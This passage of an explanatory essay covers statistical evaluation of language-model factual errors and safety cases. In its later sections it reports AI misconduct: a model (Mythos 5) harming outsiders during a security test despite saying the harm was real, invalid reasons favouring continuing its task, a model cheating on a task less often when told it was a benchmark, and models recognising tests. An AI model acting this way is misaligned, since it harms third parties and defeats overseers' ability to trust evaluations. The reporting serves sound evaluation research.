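The rule of three assumes independent claims, but *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) notes that errors within one answer tend to occur together. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same answer, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The operator then needs about 201,000 clean claims from about 10,000 answers, which is two months of the service's entire serious output.

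Checking one random claim per answer removes this penalty if errors in different answers are independent. It takes only 30,000 labels, but each must come from a different answer, and the service produces 5,000 answers with serious claims a month. The operator must therefore choose between labelling everything for two months and labelling one claim per answer for six.

The choice of unit can change a test's result even when there are no failures. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false admissions among 20 independent components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-admission rate. Splitting the same components into 54 finer units lowers the bound to 5.4%. The study based its conclusion on the 20 components, which is safer because the finer units may not be independent.

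### The floor set by grading errors

If a model grades the sample, its mistakes can outnumber the errors the operator is looking for. Suppose it wrongly rejects 0.1% of true claims. In a sample of 30,000, it will reject about 30 true claims, while a system at the limit produces only 3 false ones. The measured error rate would be about 11 times the true one. Subtracting the grader's errors requires knowing their rate to within a small fraction of 0.01%, which would take far more than 30,000 hand-labelled claims. Having people recheck the 33 or so rejected claims is much less work.

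Rechecking the claims the grader rejects doesn't reveal the false claims it accepts. If it accepts 20% of false claims, the required sample rises from 30,000 to about 37,500. But this larger sample is only enough if the 20% rate applies to the false claims that reach users, all of which have already passed the checker. A grader that misses the same kinds of errors as the checker could accept nearly all of these claims, so the sample would show almost no errors however many there were.

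Simple software faults can also cause errors far larger than a strict limit allows. Chen first scored models with a program that misread long answers. Correcting it changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The average change was 5 points, which is 500 times the limit for serious claims.

### Holding an error rate by abstaining

A system can also reduce its error rate by answering only when it is confident enough, which is called *selective answering*. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a common way to set the threshold. The operator scores the uncertainty of the system's answers on a labelled *calibration set*, calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target error rate.

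Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use a less conservative method, whose guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. With a target error rate of 15%, the accepted answers were wrong 14.3% of the time on conversational questions and 13.8% on medical ones. The system accepted 46% of its answers to the conversational questions and 59% to the medical ones, about 6 and 7 percentage points more than a method based on confidence bounds.

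A guarantee for finite samples is harder to get because the operator chooses the threshold after seeing the calibration data. For a target of 20%, one earlier rule adds 0.8 for each accepted wrong answer and subtracts 0.2 for each accepted right answer, so the total is zero when exactly 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. The rule picks the most permissive threshold whose total is low enough, so it tends to select thresholds that had few errors by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with 25 calibration answers in which the rule's true error rate is 20.8%, slightly above the target, which proves that the rule has no general guarantee.

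Their own method certifies a cautious threshold on separate data, then relaxes it by a limited amount. The table compares the two at a target of 20%, using models from Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 family.

| Questions and model | Earlier rule: answers kept | Earlier rule: error rate | Certified: answers kept | Certified: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, 32B | 99.96% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
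| Trivia, 32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| Trivia, 7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

To meet its guarantee, the certified method rejects many answers that it could have kept while staying within the target. On trivia, which is closest to plain factual recall, the smaller model answered almost no questions. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets and future questions, so an operator with an unlucky calibration set could exceed the target. An older method, Learn Then Test, has a guarantee that holds for the chosen threshold with high probability, and it kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons.

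### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

A long answer may contain both true and false claims, so a system can remove the doubtful ones and keep the rest. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a way to do this with a factuality guarantee.

1. Split each of *n* calibration answers into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and label it true or false.
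2. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim.
3. Sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed failure rate.
4. In new answers, remove every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

A new answer then contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α. This holds if the calibration questions and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning roughly that they come from the same pool in random order. The highest score of any false claim in the new answer is then equally likely to take any position among the *n* + 1 such scores.

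The third step also shows how much data a strict target needs. With 30 calibration answers and α = 5%, the threshold is the highest false score. With α = 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 calibration answers, and with fewer it has to remove everything.

An answer with no claims left counts as a success, which can make the results look better than they are. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on two older models that searched for documents in several steps. At a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of answers contained no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

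In a second study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), the models decided for themselves when to search again. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at a 95% target.

| Question set | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
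| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of all answers met the target, but 83% were empty. About one in nine of the non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim. Each question set had only 60 questions, and GPT-6 Luna labelled its own claims, so a wrong claim would count as supported if the model repeated its error when labelling.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws answers from the region where the model's claims score highly, rather than deleting claims. It reports that this method stays close to the target and gives more useful answers than filtering, especially when the claims depend on each other.

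### When the questions or the system change

These guarantees can fail when the claims being filtered differ from the calibration claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a smaller model. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

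The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated eight small models to give sets of possible answers that contain the right one 90% of the time. They then changed only how the models ran, such as the numerical precision and the *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks its most likely words. In one setup, the sets contained the right answer only 64% of the time on average, and 51% in the worst case. The effect varied widely, and some changes made the sets larger than necessary. Using the strictest threshold from all the expected settings restores the guarantee but makes the sets larger.

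A guarantee that holds on average can still fail for one class of claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that a filter calibrated on all topics met its overall target but fell short on clinical knowledge and was stricter than necessary on professional medicine. In the health service, a filter calibrated on all the claims together could meet its target mainly because it performs well on routine claims, so the operator should calibrate the serious class separately. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Cherian and others that extends the guarantee to chosen subgroups.

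### Monitoring the budget over time

An operator who tests each month's claims at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the error rate always equals the limit. More frequent testing raises that chance. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested streams of model-graded scores after every new observation and got false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

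*Anytime-valid* tests solve this problem and let the operator look as often as they like. One version works like a bet against the claim that the system is within its limit. The operator starts with 1 unit of play money. Each labelled claim multiplies it by

- *q*/*p* if the claim is false, and
- (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it is true,

where *p* is the limit and *q* is a higher error rate that the operator wants to detect. If the true rate is within the limit, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The operator can therefore raise an alarm at 20 units, however many times they have looked.

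With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and *q* set to five times that, each false claim multiplies the money by 5 and each true one shrinks it by 0.04%. If the error rate is five times the limit, it takes about 7,400 labelled claims on average to raise an alarm. An operator who labels 1,000 serious claims a month would wait more than seven months, during which serious errors alone would cause about 12,500 units of harm a month. Detecting the same fivefold increase in the routine class takes only about 150 labelled claims. Most labelling should therefore go to the serious class, even though it makes up only a tenth of the claims.

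The play money also shrinks during a long period of good performance, which delays the alarm if the system later gets worse. Starting new bets at regular intervals reduces this delay. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) restarts its bets at every step to put an upper bound on the probability of a type of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed.

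An alarm may also mean that the grader has changed, for instance because its developer updated it. To check for this, Li keeps a fixed set of items with human labels and has the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Changes in the monitored system can't affect these scores, so a shift in them suggests that the grader has changed. The method identified a change of grader version in all 60 runs, and a switch to stricter grading instructions in 110 of 120.

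Operators also change the system, often in response to errors. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) notes that the guarantee from a threshold calibrated for one model does not carry over to that model's replacement. The paper's alarm remains valid across such changes, but the operator has to fix the new model, threshold and error allowance before the next question arrives. The operator also has to reserve part of the permitted false-alarm probability for the risk that a calibration was wrong.

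## Can a safety claim rest on this kind of evaluation?

An operator whose system stays within its error budget may want to conclude that the system is safe. Operators in nuclear power and other hazardous industries support such conclusions with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. The definition it quotes refers to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a case for one use of a system doesn't cover another.

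An operator could make three different claims about a language model, and forecast scores bear on them to different degrees.

| Safety claim | What scores on factual claims contribute |
|---|---|
| The system's factual error rate is below a limit | Most of the evidence |
| Its factual errors will not cause serious harm | Part of the evidence; the operator also needs to know how severe the errors are and who acts on them |
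| The system will behave safely | Very little |

Scores contribute so little to the last claim because a system can do harm without stating anything false. For example, a health chatbot that reveals a patient's diagnosis to her employer harms her by stating something true. Systems that send messages or run programs can also do harm without stating any facts.

A model can also give the right answer about an action and take the action anyway. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took harmful actions against outsiders during a security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test. With about four of them,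 the model usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. Scoring only these answers would have shown a large improvement, but the model still continued in every run, even with all 16 pieces of information.

Five other models showed a similar gap, though its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

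### From a score to a safety claim

Scores best support the claim about harm from factual errors. For example, the operator of the health information service, with its budget of 5,000 units of harm a month, could argue as follows.

1. The claims in the test are a fair sample of the claims the system makes in use.
2. The labels are right, or the operator knows how often they are wrong.
3. The loss function gives each false claim a cost that reflects the harm it would do.
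4. The model and the checks on it fail independently.
5. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.
6. The measured loss is within the budget.
7. Therefore, the expected harm from false claims in use is within the budget.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Most of the dispute is about how an operator could know that they are.

### Sampling, labels and harm

A fair sample is easiest to defend for a narrow service. If the system answers only questions about opening hours and the doses of 200 listed drugs, the operator can test every kind of question and keep sampling after launch. The operator of a general chatbot can't list every kind of question users will ask. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering relied on well-specified system boundaries and known failure modes, which generative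 AI lacks.

Even a fair sample can miss rare questions. If one serious claim in 50,000 concerns a particular drug interaction, a random sample of 30,000 claims has a 55% chance of containing none of them. Missing them would barely affect the estimate of the overall error rate, but the operator would learn nothing about errors on that interaction. Someone defending the safety claim can test known dangerous topics separately, but this covers only the topics they think of.

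Developers also dispute whether tests are representative. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that AISI's security tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use." This is a good reason not to treat the failure rate in those tests as the rate in ordinary use, but a weaker reason to disregard the failures, because even one failure in an unusual test shows that a model can fail in that way.

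If the labels are in doubt, the defender can have people check a random sample against an official source. That is feasible for a list of drug doses but much harder for a claim about the likely cause of someone's headache.

Errors in the assumed harm are harder to detect. The health service's operator assumed that each false serious claim causes 500 units of harm if a user acts on it. Suppose one in a hundred actually causes 50,000. The average harm is then 995 units, which raises the expected monthly harm from 4,750 to about 7,200 and exceeds the budget. At the permitted error rate, only one of these more harmful errors would reach users every ten months, so the operator might not discover for years that its assumption was wrong.

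A conservative operator could assign the worst credible loss to every false serious claim. If that loss is 50,000 units, a single false claim that a user acts on would use up ten months' budget, so this bound is safe but may rule out a useful service.

A safety case also has to justify citing one score rather than another. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the main score of the AA-Omniscience test but 15th by hallucination rate.

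### Programs that failed together

The premise that checks fail independently has a long history in software engineering. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the output most of the programs agree on. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that interest has revived now that language models can write programs cheaply.

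Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random test cases and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

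The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. That is an excess of 100 standard errors. On two of the cases, eight programs failed together.

The published counts also show how often a vote of three programs would have failed. The table averages over all 2,925 trios and counts a vote as a failure when at least two of the three failed.

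| | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Vote of three, if failures were independent | 1 |
| Vote of three, as observed | 37 |

Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19, but a safety case that assumed independent failures would have understated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

Some shared faults came from ordinary misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and several of these were in the program by the most experienced real-time programmer.

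Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 how independent work can produce dependent failures. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The chance that two separately written programs both fail, averaged over inputs, is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Suppose two programs each fail 10% of the time on the hardest tenth of inputs and never on the rest. Each has an overall failure rate of 1%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of inputs. Instead, both fail on 0.1%, even if they were written separately. Two language models also fail together more often than independence predicts when the same questions are hard for both.

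Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not apply to other programs and that it didn't show that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later experiments by other teams also found dependent failures. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using different versions is more reliable than using a single version, but no agreement on how much more.

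One solution is to make the versions deliberately different. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if two methods tend to produce errors on different inputs, programs built with them can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. Checking a model's claim against an official document applies this idea better than asking a second model with similar training.

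Another answer, from Littlewood and John Rushby in 2012, uses a checker simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. An error then gets through only if the main system fails and the checker has a fault, so

chance of an undetected error ≤ (main system's error rate) × (chance that the checker has a fault).

The bound needs no assumption about how the model and the checker fail together, because whether the checker has a fault doesn't depend on the input. If 1% of the health model's serious claims are false and a small program compares every dose with an official table, a 1% chance of a fault in that program gives a bound of 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the limit. A language model can't be the checker, because nobody believes that it never errs. The 1% chance of a fault is a judgment about the program, not a measured frequency. If the installed program has a fault, it may let through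 many more errors than the bound suggests.

### Failures too rare to test for

An operator who measures the final error rate directly doesn't need to assume independence, but the measurement takes too long when the permitted rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure has to be about ten billion hours. Ten copies running side by side would take 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

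Fixing faults and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failure rate after each repair. Reaching the required rate would have meant removing 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

Assuming independence only appears to solve the problem. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to one in 100. Experiments can't establish how often the programs fail together. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence predicts. A century of testing would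 most likely reveal no joint failures, so the tester might wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They wrote in the abstract that the requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the discussions behind the 1993 paper began with requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours.

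A simple Bayesian calculation shows how little a clean record promises. Suppose someone starts with no view about the failure rate, treating all values as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

Without other evidence that it is reliable, a system that has run for a year without a failure has only a 50% chance of getting through the next year without one. Raising that chance to 99.9% would take 999 years without a failure.

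Butler and Finelli did identify an exception. A system may be testable even at very low failure rates if it receives inputs slowly but engineers can test it quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their required test time falls to 1.3 years. They doubted that flight control would qualify, because its inputs arrive at least ten times a second. A language model fits the exception better, because its developer can run many copies at once and generate a year's answers in a short time. But Butler and Finelli also noted that testers have to determine whether each output is correct, which is the slow part of testing factual claims.

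The health service's limit of one false serious claim in 10,000 is far less strict than a flight system's, and about 30,000 labelled claims with none false can support it. Showing with 95% confidence that a disaster happens less than once in ten years would take 30 years' worth of output without one, by the rule of three. At 100,000 serious claims a month, that is 36 million labelled claims. An operator can therefore use testing to support a limit on ordinary false claims, but needs other evidence, such as the simple dose checker, to support a claim that disasters almost never happen.

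### Models that can recognize a test

A safety claim based on this kind of evaluation assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. That assumption can fail if the model's answers depend on whether the prompt looks like a test, or if its developer trained it to do well on the score. By contrast, a recession forecast calculated from interest rates is the same whether or not anyone scores it.

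Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each took serious actions outside its assigned task. Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage in 60% of runs, while its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs mentioned a possible test of its conduct, but such mentions were far more common in runs of the later Anthropic models. AISI therefore could not tell how much of the decline came from better behaviour and how much from the models recognizing the test.

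Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, and it may have done things it would not have done to real people. AISI still recommends treating misconduct in such tests as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher writing as peralice, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the only change was an opening line in the prompt describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls these results very tentative, and the comparison used a single artificial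 task.

Developers' figures don't show how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. Anthropic reported signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous author cheema, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

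These studies concern conduct, and it is unclear whether models also make fewer factual errors when they recognize a test. The effect could be large. Suppose a model makes false claims 0.5% of the time when it treats a prompt as a test and 2% of the time otherwise. If it treats 80% of test prompts and 5% of ordinary prompts as tests, its measured error rate is 0.8% but its rate in use is 1.9%, and a larger test wouldn't reveal the difference.

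For factual claims, a defender has a strong reply, because the operator can sample answers from real use and label them afterwards, so the test and the use are the same. This works much less well for dangerous actions, which the operator wants to prevent rather than count. Evaluators can instead make their tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models as coding assistants inside an AI company, in scenarios that the models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. Newer models may be better at distinguishing them.

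Errors in use may also be biased in a way that tests of neutral facts don't reveal. AISI's researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons that models gave when asked whether the affected person was real. All of them favored the answer that the person was simulated, which would have let the model continue with its task. A model may therefore be well calibrated about treaties and capital cities but overconfident about claims that determine whether it can finish a task. Operators of systems that carry out tasks should sample those claims separately.

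Training against a grader's score can also make the grader miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even if the model never recognizes a test. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims in 10,000, and the grader accepts 20 of them. The developer trains the model until 90% of the errors that the grader can detect are gone. The model now makes 28 false claims, but the grader detects only 8. Correcting for the grader's original miss rate of 20% gives an estimate of 10, little more than a third of the true number. The developer can avoid this error by keeping a set of human-labelled claims out of training and using it to measure the grader's miss rate again afterward.

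Continued monitoring is the most common reply to all of these worries. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it monitors for misconduct whenever outside users run the model with tools, but acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. AISI adds that a monitor may accept invalid reasons that a model gives for an action. For factual errors, Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a procedure that bounds the rate of false answers among those the system accepts and identifies questions for which no acceptable bound is possible. The bound still depends on some way of recognizing false answers.

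### Factual errors in system cards and rules

Developers now publish factual-error results in *system cards*, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes them in its assessment of alignment, or whether the model acts as intended. When answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

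The company doesn't appear to have based its judgment of severe risk on these results. The same system card raises its rating of the risk that misaligned behaviour will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", and attributes the change to recent incidents in security tests. That seems reasonable, since an accuracy score provides little information about such incidents.

OpenAI lists hallucination tests among its safety evaluations, which it describes as one part of its decisions about safety and deployment. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, an older model, reported errors in 0.8% of claims and at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. A model with web access did the grading. The second figure is more relevant to a user who acts on a whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that calibration figures are even rarer.

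Anthropic's card lists two sets of rules for the most capable models that the company must meet: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Both focus on severe dangers, such as help with weapons, and neither sets a numerical limit on ordinary factual errors. The EU's AI Act separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy in high-risk uses but doesn't specify a number.

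Older software standards disagree about how far to trust reliability figures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data about a program's development, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

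### Indispensable numbers or false precision?

Littlewood and Strigini argue in their abstract that anyone who takes a quantitative approach to risk must state the requirements as quantities and show rigorously that the system meets them. An operator who declines to estimate an error rate still has to decide whether to release the system, and that decision rests on an implicit estimate that nobody can check. Measurement can also overturn a comfortable belief. Knight and Leveson needed a million test cases to show that separately written programs share so many failures.

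The opposing worry is that a precise figure hides doubts about the argument behind it. Suppose a test supports an error rate of 1 in 10,000, provided that its premises hold. An assessor is 90% sure that they do, and thinks the rate would be 1 in 100 if they don't. The expected error rate is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

about 11 times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that a premise is false, so labelling another 30,000 claims of the same kind would barely help. The operator would learn more by checking whether the sample matches real use or whether the grader shares the model's mistakes.

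This worry justifies reporting the doubts alongside the figure, but not withholding it. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability, but such levels are still useful for many services. If the health service's operator labels claims from real use and finds that the error rate after all checks is below 1 in 10,000, that is good evidence for a limit on factual errors in that service over that period. It is weak evidence about a new version of the model, and almost no evidence about what the model would do if the operator let it contact patients or change their prescriptions.
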